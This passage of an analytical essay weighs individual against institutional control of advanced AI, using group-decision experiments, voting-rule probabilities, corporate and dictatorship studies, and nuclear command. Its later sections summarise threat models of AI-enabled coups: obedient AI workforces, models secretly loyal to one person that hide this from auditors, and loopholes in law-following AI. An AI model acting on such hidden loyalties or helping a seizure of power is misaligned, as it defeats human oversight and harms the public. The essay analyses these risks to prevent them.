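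Repetition may help groups more than individuals. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons far enough ahead, they all choose zero. Groups and individuals began with similar numbers, but groups moved towards zero faster in later rounds. An organisation that makes the same kind of decision every month could therefore become quite easy to predict. This would be less useful for predicting a decision that it makes only once, such as whether to use superintelligence against a rival.

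### Anger, bidding and sunk costs

The games above mostly test generosity, greed and fear. When supporters of institutions say that a person might use AI out of passion, they mean something closer to anger. The power-to-take game provokes something like anger. One player decides how much of another player's money to take, and the victim can then destroy some or all of their own money before the transfer. When takers claimed 80% or more, individual victims destroyed about 62% of their money on average, even though this left them with less.

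If group discussion filtered out anger, groups of victims should destroy less than individual victims. But Kugler and colleagues report that Ronald Bosman and two colleagues found no difference between groups and individuals in this game. One experiment cannot prove that no difference exists, though this one tests the idea more directly than the many experiments on generosity do.

Competition may sometimes make groups less rational. In some auctions, an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, so the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it most. Kugler and colleagues cite studies in which groups overpaid more than individuals, and treat highly competitive settings as an exception to their general conclusion. The evidence is thin, though. Charness and Sutter report that in one of these studies, winning groups overbid significantly more than individuals in only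 one of four treatments, and in a separate experiment on company takeovers, groups bid better than individuals.

Groups also do worse with sunk costs (costs that can't be recovered). In an experiment by Glen Whyte, groups made more mistakes than individuals when deciding whether to put more money into a failing project. An AI company that has already spent billions of dollars on a model might be similarly tempted to continue when safety tests go badly. But discussion reduced overconfidence by 24% in another experiment, so the company's directors might judge their chances more realistically.

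### Polarisation and groupthink

Group polarisation means that discussion pushes members further in the direction they already favoured. James Stoner found an early form of it in 1961. He asked people to advise someone choosing between a hard problem with a large reward and several easy problems with small rewards. They first gave their advice separately, then discussed the choice and agreed on a recommendation as a group. The groups recommended the hard problem, which was the riskier option, more often than individuals had. Later researchers found that some groups became more cautious instead.

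According to Kugler and colleagues, substantial evidence supports polarisation. Members may want to fit in with the group, or to appear slightly better than average by its standards. They also hear more arguments for the side most of them already support. An AI developer whose staff joined to build superintelligence quickly could therefore end up with a more reckless plan than its average employee would have chosen. A developer that attracted cautious people could become even more cautious.

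Evidence on whether groups take more risks in general is mixed. In experiments with lotteries, some researchers found groups more cautious than individuals, others found them less cautious, and others found no difference. Polarisation is partly predictable. An outsider who knows which way the members lean can guess which way discussion will push them, though it is harder to guess how far.

Groupthink is the better-known idea, but it has weaker support. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that members of a close-knit group stop criticising each other's ideas to avoid conflict, and so make bad decisions. He thought stress and a domineering leader made this worse. Kugler and colleagues call the supporting findings "sparse". Some researchers found no groupthink even under the conditions that should produce it, and experiments have seldom shown the bad decisions Janis predicted. But laboratory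 experiments are poorly suited to detecting groupthink, because students who have just met have little loyalty to each other and no careers at stake.

There is better evidence for a less dramatic problem, which is that groups tend to repeat information most members already have and neglect what only one or two know. If every director of an AI company knows the launch date and the sales forecast, but only one has read about a failed safety test, the board is likely to spend most of its meeting on the launch and the forecast, even if nobody is trying to suppress the bad news.

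### From students to boards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small groups of students playing unfamiliar games for small amounts of money. In the accountability experiment, every participant received £1 for the game whatever she chose. Researchers have also found the competitive tendency of groups in Japan and the Netherlands, and in diaries of everyday life, so it is probably not limited to American or British students. But these studies don't show how strong the tendency would be among experienced directors with billions of dollars at stake.

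How a group communicates also seems to affect how selfishly it acts. In a game where an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work, groups that discussed the wage by computer paid less than individual employers. Groups that met face to face paid about the same as individuals, and when they played the worker, they chose to work harder than individuals did. Boards are usually more like the face-to-face groups, so experiments that use typed messages may exaggerate how selfish boards would be.

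A more serious limit is that most of the groups had no internal conflicts over money. Kugler and colleagues compare individuals only with what they call unitary groups, whose members share the same financial interest in the outcome. The founders, investors and employees of an AI company often want different things, as did the members of the House of Commons that Hume described. Their disagreements might make the company less predictable than a laboratory group, but might also give someone inside a reason to object on behalf of outsiders.

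The groups also had little hierarchy. In most of the experiments, nobody could promote or dismiss anyone else, and disagreeing risked at most an awkward conversation. If a company's founder can dismiss every director, the board may add little knowledge or criticism but still encourage the founder to put the company ahead of everyone else.

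## How sharing authority changes the range of outcomes

A board can make a company safer even if its directors are no wiser or kinder than the founder, because several people are less likely to all make the same mistake than one person is to make it alone. But if the company urgently needs to stop something, waiting for several people to agree can be worse than leaving the decision to one.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two extreme structures for choosing projects when people sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if people at every level approve it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, so a project that one person rejects may still be approved by another. A hierarchy therefore blocks more bad projects than a polyarchy, but also more good ones.

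In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees to their analysis, which act when a set number of members agree. The best number depends on how much is lost by approving a bad project and by rejecting a good one. A larger committee evaluates each project more thoroughly but takes up more of its members' time.

### Five people and one decision

Suppose five people run an AI company, and one of them proposes releasing a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Each of the five has a 10% chance of favouring the release, independently of the others. If one designated person decides, the chance of a release is 10%. If the decision needs a majority, at least three people have to favour the release, and the chance falls to 0.9%. If it needs all five, the chance is 0.001%. But if any of the five can release the model without asking the others,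 the company avoids a release only when all five hold back, which happens 59% of the time, so the chance of a release is 41%.

Now suppose the model is already in use and the company needs to shut it down. The evidence of danger is unclear, so each person has only a 40% chance of favouring a halt. One person deciding alone halts the model 40% of the time, a group that needs a majority 32%, and a group that must be unanimous only 1%. The table gives the results for every voting rule.

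| Who has to agree | Dangerous release happens | Necessary halt happens |
|---|---|---|
| One person, who decides for everyone | 10% | 40% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 92% |
| Any two | 8% | 66% |
| Any three (a majority) | 0.9% | 32% |
| Any four | 0.05% | 9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 1% |

Requiring more votes makes any action less likely, including stopping, so it matters a great deal whether the company needs consent to proceed or to stop. Suppose the five have to vote every month to keep the model running. If renewal takes a simple majority, three people have to vote against it to stop the model, and the chance of a halt is still 32%. If renewal takes four votes, any two people can stop the model, and the chance rises to 66%. If it takes all five, any one of them can stop it, and the chance is 92%.

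Letting any two of the five act gives better results than a sole decision-maker in both cases. The company can do better still by using different rules for different decisions. If a release needs all five votes and a halt needs only one, the dangerous release almost never happens and the necessary halt usually does.

This arrangement would also produce many needless halts. If each person has a 10% chance of wanting to stop a safe model, at least one of them will want to stop it 41% of the time. Someone also has to decide which actions count as halts. A founder who wants to disable a rival's computers might say he is halting a dangerous model.

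Majority voting exaggerates whichever view is more common. In the example, each member is more likely than not to oppose a halt, so a majority halts the model less often than a single member would. If clearer evidence raised each person's chance of favouring a halt to 60%, a majority would stop the model 68% of the time. A majority is therefore safer than one of its members only on questions the members usually get right. Directors may have a good record on budgets and hiring, but that record is weak evidence of how well they would judge a kind of danger nobody has seen before.

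### The unilateralist's curse

The 41% chance of a dangerous release is an example of what *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the unilateralist's curse. The paper considers several people who all want only the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each follows his own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone, because the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

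People who know about the curse can correct for it. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of favouring a dangerous release and a 60% chance of favouring a safe one, and that half of all proposed releases are safe. A founder who favours a release and considers only his own judgement should think it 86% likely to be safe. If he learns that the other four all oppose it, the figure falls to 19%. It falls this far even if the others are only as good at judging as he is, provided they made up their minds independently.

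Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which asks people who could act alone to give weight to what the rest of the group would do. An individual holder can follow this principle, but nobody can make him do it. A board that requires a majority doesn't have to rely on each member following it, because a member who ignores the others still cannot act without a majority.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the recommendation, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. People who acted without permission have sometimes done a great deal of good. Petrov relied on his own judgement when he treated the missile warning as a false alarm. But he held back an action rather than starting one, so a rule that lets one person stop an action but not start one would have allowed what he did.

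The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people gain the power to act alone. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of favouring a dangerous release, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. With twenty people, it is 88%. Sharing power within one organisation therefore reduces this risk, while dividing power among several independent holders increases it. A reckless act is more likely if five founders each control equally powerful AI than if one founder controls all of it, although the one founder would have no rival to resist him.

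### Directors who think alike

The figures above assume that people judge independently, which colleagues rarely do. The effect is easiest to calculate when a board compromises instead of voting yes or no. Suppose that *n* directors each have a view on how many months to delay a release, and the board adopts the average. If each director's view has a variance of *s*², and the correlation between any two directors' views is *r*, the variance of the board's decision is

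*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The formula comes from adding *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², then dividing by *n*². If the directors' views are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the variance shrinks to *s*²/*n*. If their views always move together, *r* is 1 and the variance is *s*², the same as for one director. The next table shows the standard deviation of the board's decision, in months, if one director's is six months.

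| Correlation between directors | Board of 5 | Board of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Adding directors cannot reduce the variance of a board's decisions below *rs*², where *r* is the correlation between directors' judgments and *s*² is the variance of each director's judgment. If the correlation is 0.5, the decisions of a hundred directors vary about as much as those of two people who think independently. A company that wants steadier decisions would usually do better to add one director with a different background than ten like those it already has.

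*Fallibility in human organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses a well-known theorem that engineers can build a completely reliable machine from unreliable parts if they use enough of them. Sah notes that this requires an infinite number of parts, which would be infinitely expensive. Even infinitely many parts would not help if they all tended to fail together.

A founder who appoints the directors can remove the benefit of having a board without changing any of its rules. Suppose the founder is one of the five people in the first example, and one of the others always votes with him. The chance that a majority approves the dangerous release rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. If two of the others always vote with him, he has a permanent majority and the chance is 10%, the same as if he decided alone, even though five people still vote.

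Directors can also think alike without being loyal to anyone. They may have spent their careers in the same few companies, or read the same staff reports before each meeting. If they all consult the same AI system, like the council that relied on Apex's technology, they will share its errors. Averaging their judgments doesn't correct a mistake they all make, so if every director underestimates the necessary delay by six months, the board will too.

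*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), also by Sah and Stiglitz, finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A person with that power can improve or damage a great many appointments, depending on how capable they are.

### Powerful chief executives and large boards

If these models are right, companies with powerful chief executives should have more extreme results than others, both good and bad. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this on 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if that person had founded the company, was the only manager on its board, or also held the other top titles. They then measured the gap between each company's monthly stock return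 and the return predicted from the whole market's movement, and checked whether the gap was larger under powerful chief executives. They controlled for differences in size, age, debt, industry and several other factors.

The gap was about 18.5% larger in companies whose founder was chief executive, and about 4.6% larger where the chief executive was the only manager on the board. Whether the chief executive held several titles made no clear difference. Adams and colleagues also found that a founder-led company's returns varied about 22% more over the whole period.

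These effects came mostly from industries where managers have a lot of freedom. In industries such as oil refining, where they have less, a powerful chief executive made almost no difference to the volatility of stock returns. This matters for AI because the holder of a very capable system could have far more freedom than the head of any company in the sample.

Volatile companies might also choose powerful leaders, rather than become volatile because of them. Adams and colleagues found that unusually good or bad returns did not predict that a chief executive would become the only manager on the board, but such returns became more likely after one did. They also compared companies by how many founders they had had and whether those founders had died before 1992. Both affect the chance that a founder is still in charge but should have little direct effect on volatility years later. The estimated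 effect of a founder was larger in this test than in the simpler comparison. Neither test is conclusive, but together they make it unlikely that reverse causation explains the whole result.

Adams and colleagues found that powerful chief executives did not produce worse results on average. They conclude that companies that weaken their chief executives give up some chance of spectacular success in return for steadier performance. However, their sample contains only companies that were among the 500 largest in 1998. It excludes founders who had already ruined their companies by then, and those cases matter most to anyone worried about the worst outcomes.

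One result counts against the argument about like-minded directors. Chief executives helped choose new directors in about 40% of the cases that Adams and colleagues examined, and returns were no more variable in those companies than in the others. The researchers suggest that chief executives may influence appointments even without a formal role, which would make the two groups of companies more alike than they look. Another possible explanation is that boards leave most decisions to managers, so who sits on the board matters less than which managers can contradict the chief executive. If the second explanation is right, an AI company might gain more from a safety chief whom the founder cannot overrule than from a few extra outside directors.

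Board size seems to matter too. Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, found that companies with larger boards had less variable stock returns, profits and research spending. Financial analysts also made smaller errors in forecasting these companies' results, which is the closest thing here to direct evidence that shared authority makes an organisation easier for outsiders to predict. Cheng attributes the lower variability to larger boards needing more compromise to reach agreement, which makes their decisions less extreme. But steadier companies may also be more likely to acquire large boards.

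Companies with larger boards also spent less on research and development, and bought or restructured businesses less often. In an AI company, such caution might slow a dangerous race, but it might also slow the research needed to make the next model safe.

Differences between leaders may have little effect compared with everything else that affects a company. Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021) reports Bris and Zargari's conclusion that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns. That is a good reason to expect little from replacing an ordinary chief executive, but it is less reassuring about a leader whose AI could overcome the competitors and regulators that limit other companies.

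### When national leaders die

National leaders may be a better guide to what people do with great power. But their effects are hard to separate from luck, partly because leaders often lose office when the economy does badly. Jones and Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. The timing of the deaths had nothing to do with the economy, so unusually large changes in growth would suggest that the leaders had made a difference.

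Growth changed more than usual after leaders' deaths, with a variance about 31% higher than it would otherwise have been. It rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. Jones and Olken estimated from the higher variance that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual.

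The effect came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better than average added 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. Over twenty years, that would make a country roughly 50% richer than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest where autocrats ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Their most dramatic cases include China, where growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death, and Mozambique, where the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and then grew by 2.4% a year.

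Leaders of the poorest countries did not seem to affect growth either. Jones and Olken speculate that some of these states were too weak for anyone to do much good or harm through them. Obedient AI could remove this limit, because a ruler who had it would not need a competent civil service to carry out his plans.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, are more sceptical. They accept that leaders in general affect growth, but tried to identify which ones do, using a method that education researchers developed to estimate how much individual teachers contribute to test scores. Of about 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years, only about 45 had an effect they could distinguish from zero. Some of those 45 were little known, and many famous leaders were not among them.

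A leader's contribution to growth is hard to estimate, mainly because growth varies so much from year to year. Easterly and Pennings ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true contribution, then estimated it from average growth during the leader's time in office. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5 points, and the best method they could find reduced this to 1.3.

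This is consistent with the finding that autocrats differ more than democratic leaders do. Easterly and Pennings also found more underlying variation among autocrats, but growth in autocracies is so erratic that autocrats were no more likely than other leaders to have a measurable effect. Their result is a stronger objection to the hope that people could choose a good autocrat. If decades of economic records rarely show which rulers were good for growth, people choosing one person to control superintelligence would have even less evidence to guide them.

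It is also not certain that autocrats vary more than democratic leaders. *Shrinking dictators* (2017), an early version of Easterly and Pennings's research, found that the answer depended on the edition of a standard growth dataset. The two groups varied equally in one edition, while in a later one autocrats varied more, but not with every statistical method. The paper also reports that Johnson and colleagues repeated the Jones and Olken test with revised data and found the opposite, that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats had no clear effect. Only 22 of the 57 deaths were in democracies, so fragile results are not surprising. The evidence from companies is firmer, though it concerns people with much less power.

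### Whether a wide spread is worth having

People who agree that individual control leads to more extreme outcomes still disagree about whether that is bad. Defenders of individual control usually expect AI development to end in disaster unless somebody changes its course. If they are right, a narrow range of outcomes around the default would be mostly disastrous.

Suppose outcomes are scored on a scale where humanity survives only if the score is above zero, and the scores follow a normal distribution. If the average is 1, the chance of disaster is 16% when the standard deviation is 1 and 31% when it is 2, so the wider spread is worse. If the average is −1, the chance of survival is 16% when the standard deviation is 1 and 31% when it is 2, so the wider spread is better. Disagreements about who should control AI may therefore stem from disagreements about how dangerous it is by default.

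Defenders of individual control add that a founder does not want to die, so he would use his power to cancel a model that could kill everyone. In a large bureaucracy, every manager might privately want to stop, but none might have the authority. But a founder's fear of death only helps if he believes the danger is real, and someone who has spent twenty years building a technology may be slow to believe that it will kill him. Directors do not want to die either, and they are less able than the founder to cancel the model only if the company's rules make it hard for a few frightened people to stop the others.

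Some AI safety researchers also doubt that a committee could guide the world through the arrival of superintelligence, given how committee-driven institutions work today. They would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but do not expect one in time, so they think the task may fall to whoever is building the most advanced system. They argue that this small group should prevent the immediate catastrophe and then leave the question of what the future should be like to a process that allows moral views to change. The plan would avoid the worst faults of both committees and autocrats if the group kept to it, but the group would have to give up its power when nobody could force it to.

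Opponents of individual control reply that an unusually reckless founder does more harm than an unusually cautious one does good, because one developer can push the whole industry forward by releasing a dangerous model but cannot make the others pause. Some of them add that founder-controlled developers seem to have poorer safety records, perhaps because people who insist on keeping control also like taking risks.

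To see the effect of this asymmetry, suppose the earlier example has five equally advanced developers, and a release by any one of them would be disastrous. If a single person controls each developer and has a 10% chance of favouring release, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 41%. If a board of five such people decides by majority at each developer, the chance is about 4%. Suppose instead that safety requires all five developers to halt, and each person has a 40% chance of favouring a halt. All five developers then halt 1% of the time under individual control and 0.3% of the time under majority boards. In this example, individual control makes a general halt slightly more likely, but it also makes a reckless release much more likely.

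The chance that all five developers stop also depends on their boards' voting rules. If any one director on each board could order a halt, all five would stop 67% of the time. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since each company would know that a halt might let a rival take the lead, and its shareholders would have a strong reason to change the rule or replace the director who used it.

The asymmetry is much weaker if one developer is far ahead of the others. A halt by that developer alone might then delay the danger. In the example, a founder would order a halt 40% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority board. With a large enough lead, the developer might even be able to use its AI to stop everyone else's. One cautious person could then do what five separate companies could not, but a reckless or cruel person could use the same AI to take control of everyone else.

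## What restrains a leader inside an institution, and how AI weakens it

A leader who wants to misuse an institution's power can rarely do it alone. Some people have to turn the order into a plan, others have to carry it out, and everyone who knows about it has to keep quiet. Most of what restrains the head of a company or government comes from this need for other people's work, so AI that can do that work weakens the restraint.

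### From the order to the act

On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor who was demanding recordings of Nixon's White House conversations. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. After a public outcry, Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who sought the same recordings. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Nixon had to hand them over. He resigned about two weeks later, after senior members of his party told him how few senators still supported him.

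Nixon's order met most of the obstacles that an abusive order can meet inside an institution.

| Stage | How the order can fail | Why the leader cannot ignore this |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Advisers object | He needs their knowledge |
| Execution | Staff refuse, stall or do the job badly | He needs their work |
| Secrecy | Someone tells a journalist, a director or a legislator | He cannot hide the plan from the people carrying it out |
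| Review | A board, court or legislature blocks or reverses the order | Staff will follow its ruling rather than his |
| Removal | A board, party or legislature dismisses him | Staff will stop obeying him |

The first three obstacles exist only because the leader needs help. The last two also depend on staff, though less obviously. Directors and judges learn about most abuses from people inside the institution. A court has no troops, so its ruling matters only if officials comply. A board's attempt to dismiss a chief executive can fail if employees side with him, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

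A refusal stops an order only if the leader can't find anyone else willing to carry it out, and Nixon needed just two more attempts after the first refusal. A single leak, however, can be enough to stop a plan. If a plan needs fifty people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, that chance falls to 23%. Choosing loyal staff also helps the leader, but even if each of the fifty has only a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of a leak is 39%.

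People often obey terrible orders, and whether they do depends partly on what they expect their colleagues to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues that military coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Plotters therefore try to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. This worked often enough for more than 200 coups to succeed worldwide between 1950 and 2010, so relying on human staff does not guarantee safety.

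### Dictators who answer to someone

Dictatorships provide some evidence on how much insiders matter, because voters and courts do little to restrain any dictator, but some dictators have to answer to colleagues. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) examined which kinds of dictatorship start military conflicts. In some, senior members of the ruling party or a junta (a group of ruling officers) can punish or remove the leader for a bad foreign policy. Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when the leader has no such group to fear.

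Civilian dictatorships with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Personalist rulers with a military background, the "strongmen" of the title, were the most likely to start disputes with other countries. So fear of voters cannot be the only thing that keeps governments out of conflicts. A few dozen party officials who want to keep their positions and can dismiss the leader may have a similar effect.

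Weeks gives two reasons why personalist rulers are more dangerous. Nobody can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent one, and the people who reach such a position tend to be more willing by temperament to use force. The second reason makes the effect of the first harder to measure, because if ruthless people are more likely to win absolute power, part of the difference between the two kinds of regime comes from who rules rather than from who can stop him. Both reasons count against individuals holding power over AI, but only the first gives reason to think that constraining an existing leader would change his behaviour.

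Restraint also depends on the insiders' views. Military officers are less sceptical about using force than civilian officials are, so a junta restrains its leader less, or even encourages the use of force. Similarly, a board full of people who joined an AI company to beat its rivals might prefer to remove a cautious chief executive, even though it has the power to remove a reckless one.

Researchers disagree about how much one-man rule and military rule each contribute to the danger of conflict. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) builds on earlier findings that single-party regimes are somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships, and that personalist regimes, where one man rules, are more prone to conflict. Other researchers have found military governments more belligerent than civilian ones. These studies compare countries that differ in many other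 ways, so they don't show what would happen if the same dictator gained or lost a party that could dismiss him.

They also don't explain why insiders have any hold over a dictator. It is plausibly because he needs them, since generals command the troops, party secretaries run the provinces, and ministers collect the taxes. If AI systems that answered to the ruler could do these jobs, the party might go on meeting and voting, but its members would have little left to threaten him with. The regime could then change from the more peaceful kind to the more dangerous kind while its rules stayed the same.

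### One decision for one person

An institution can also deliberately give one person authority over a particular decision. The president of the United States has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask military advisers for their opinion, but the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). General John Hyten, who then commanded the country's nuclear forces, said his job was to give advice and the authority to order a launch lay with the president. An earlier edition of the primer, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Defense Primers*, adds that the president does not need the agreement of Congress either.

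A large organisation exists to carry out this one person's decision. The system that detects attacks, informs the president and passes on orders consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by some estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). According to a Defense Department handbook quoted in the primer, the system is meant to let the president authorise the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis and to prevent unauthorised or accidental use. Its safeguards are designed to stop everyone except the president from ordering that use, and they can't check whether a genuine order is sane.

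The usual justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is speed. A missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, which leaves no time for a vote. Congress can remove a president, but not that quickly. For this decision, the American government therefore fails the consent test for an institutional holder and passes the removal test only in theory.

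Even here, people remain between the order and the launch. Robert Kehler, a retired commander of the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Nixon's last months, later said he had told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual presidential order. He had no clear legal authority to do this. The instruction would have worked only because the commanders could agree to wait, whereas a fully automated system that obeyed the president would have carried out the order without checking with Schlesinger.

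Fourteen people have been US president since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, and none has used nuclear weapons again. For most of that time, the threat of retaliation restrained them from launching a nuclear attack on a major rival. A leader whose AI could disable every rival's weapons would not face that threat. This makes the presidents' record weaker evidence for supporters of individual control, who could cite it to show that a single person can handle terrible power responsibly.

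Sole authority could spread if AI speeds up other decisions. Once cyberattacks or drone battles last seconds rather than hours, governments may find speed just as convincing a reason to let one person, or an AI acting on that person's standing orders, make many decisions that now pass through a long line of officers.

### Three ways to need fewer people

The coup report, published in April 2025, is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI systems at the time did not. Forethought identifies three ways AI this capable could make it easier for a small group, or even one person, to seize power.

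The first is a workforce loyal to the leader. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose loyalty they have to earn and keep. A leader could have AI trained to be loyal to him from the start. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because the public and the courts will want AI in government and the army to follow the law. But leaders already have authority over their institutions and good excuses for using it. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. Its developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots therefore carry out some of his illegal orders, although no one agreed that they should.

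The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. In 2025, secretly doing this to a prominent model would still have been very hard, because the deception was crude and training a model to do it took a lot of skilled work. Both obstacles could disappear once AI does most of the work of developing AI. A chief executive could then tell the company's systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. When an army later inspected the systems it was buying, the people who might have noticed the change would have been gone from the company for years.

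The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the rest. Access could also narrow inside that developer. Many researchers can use the newest models today because they need them for their work, but if AI takes over the research, only a few executives or officials may still have a reason to use them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and may never be released. They found almost no rules on how companies use such systems internally, so a group could accumulate a great deal of power before anyone outside knew the system existed.

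These three dangers reinforce one another. Staff who are openly loyal to a chief executive will help him create secretly loyal systems, and exclusive access to the best AI will help him hide them from auditors with weaker tools. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that launching a coup, running Amazon or invading a country currently takes a great many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be, and she expects AI to remove that limit.

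The argument is a forecast, and parts of it could be wrong. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties may improve as fast as methods for creating them. Several developers might stay close enough in ability to inspect each other's systems. Armies are usually slow to trust new weapons. But a plotter would not need full automation, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept everyone else from intervening.

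### An institution that behaves like its head

An institution staffed by obedient AI may behave much like the person in charge of it. Suppose that over several years, a founder replaces nearly all of his company's 3,000 employees with AI that follows his instructions. The bylaws stay the same and the board still meets every month, so the company is still an institution on paper. But there is no longer an engineer to warn a director about a failed safety test, or a lawyer to refuse to sign a misleading statement. The directors can vote against anything they learn about, but the founder has considerable control over what they learn because his AI writes the reports they read.

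Several advantages of institutions then weaken. Weber's office rules filtered out a manager's anger because a colleague with no stake in the quarrel had to approve the manager's request. An AI colleague that answers to the same manager will approve it. Shared authority narrowed the range of outcomes because different people made different mistakes, but copies of one obedient model will all carry out the same person's mistake. Outsiders who want to predict what the company will do would have to study the founder's moods as well as the company's interests.

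An institution can still restrain its founder through decisions that formally require a vote. A board that insists on approving major releases, for example, keeps that power however few people the company employs. The founder also still needs electricity, chips, customers and government permission, all of which outsiders can withhold. How much freedom he gains depends on how many important decisions he can make without a vote, and on whether outsiders find out in time to respond.

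Partial automation also leaves some restraint. If AI does forty-five of the fifty jobs in the earlier example, each of the remaining five people can still expose the plan. They may have more influence than before, since the leader has fewer substitutes for them. But he has fewer people to select, watch and reward, and he can put his closest allies in those jobs.

Obedient staff also have advantages, because officials who can refuse an abusive order can also sabotage a lawful one. Officers who disobeyed a legitimate government carried out many of those 200 coups. Replacing them with AI that reliably obeyed the lawful authorities would prevent such coups, but it is hard to do this without also losing the loyal officers who would refuse to fire on a crowd.

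### AI that refuses

One solution is to build AI that does what those loyal officers would have done. Supporters of "law-following AI" want developers to train AI agents to obey the law even when they are ordered to break it. Forethought recommends this, and also wants developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or create secret loyalties. It suggests that AI should alert independent people when anyone asks for help with a coup, which might replace some of the leaks that would disappear with human staff.

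Developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Its reasoning is close to the argument here. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to provide the check that their refusals once provided. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions its models receive so that customers cannot override the company's most basic rules.

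An AI that refuses some orders gives its holder less power than a fully obedient one would, and some of that lost power goes to whoever wrote the rules for refusing. That may be a good exchange, but it makes the exact wording of the rules very important.

Training AI to follow the law is not enough by itself. In another of the coup report's scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some staff also ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would slow the work. Creating secret loyalties may not be a crime, so the AI engineer does it when told to. Even where a law exists, an AI system may not know enough about the situation to see that an order breaks it. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim that the law is on their side.

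The rules then need an interpreter, and Forethought sees a danger in each of the obvious choices. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain enormous power, including through intentions they never stated. If it defers to a committee or a supreme court, that body could seize power by issuing outrageous rulings. Human officials would ignore a court that declared itself the government, but AI trained to defer to the court would obey it. If the AI relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find an unforeseen loophole. The report's main advice is to test the rules in advance against a huge number of strange cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

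AI also refuses orders differently from people. Fifty officials will react to an order in different ways, so one of them may well object even if most are cowards. Fifty copies of one model will probably all comply or all refuse. A good rule built into the model could therefore protect the public better than the individual consciences of human staff, but one loophole would remove all of that protection. A leader could also test different versions of an order on a private copy of the model until he found one that worked. The copies he later used would have no record of those attempts, whereas a general who had heard the first version would remember it.

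Armies may be reluctant to buy AI that can refuse orders. Current military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. To prevent a coup, an autonomous weapon would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal. Officers might reasonably worry that it would also refuse orders during a war.

### Who can change the rules

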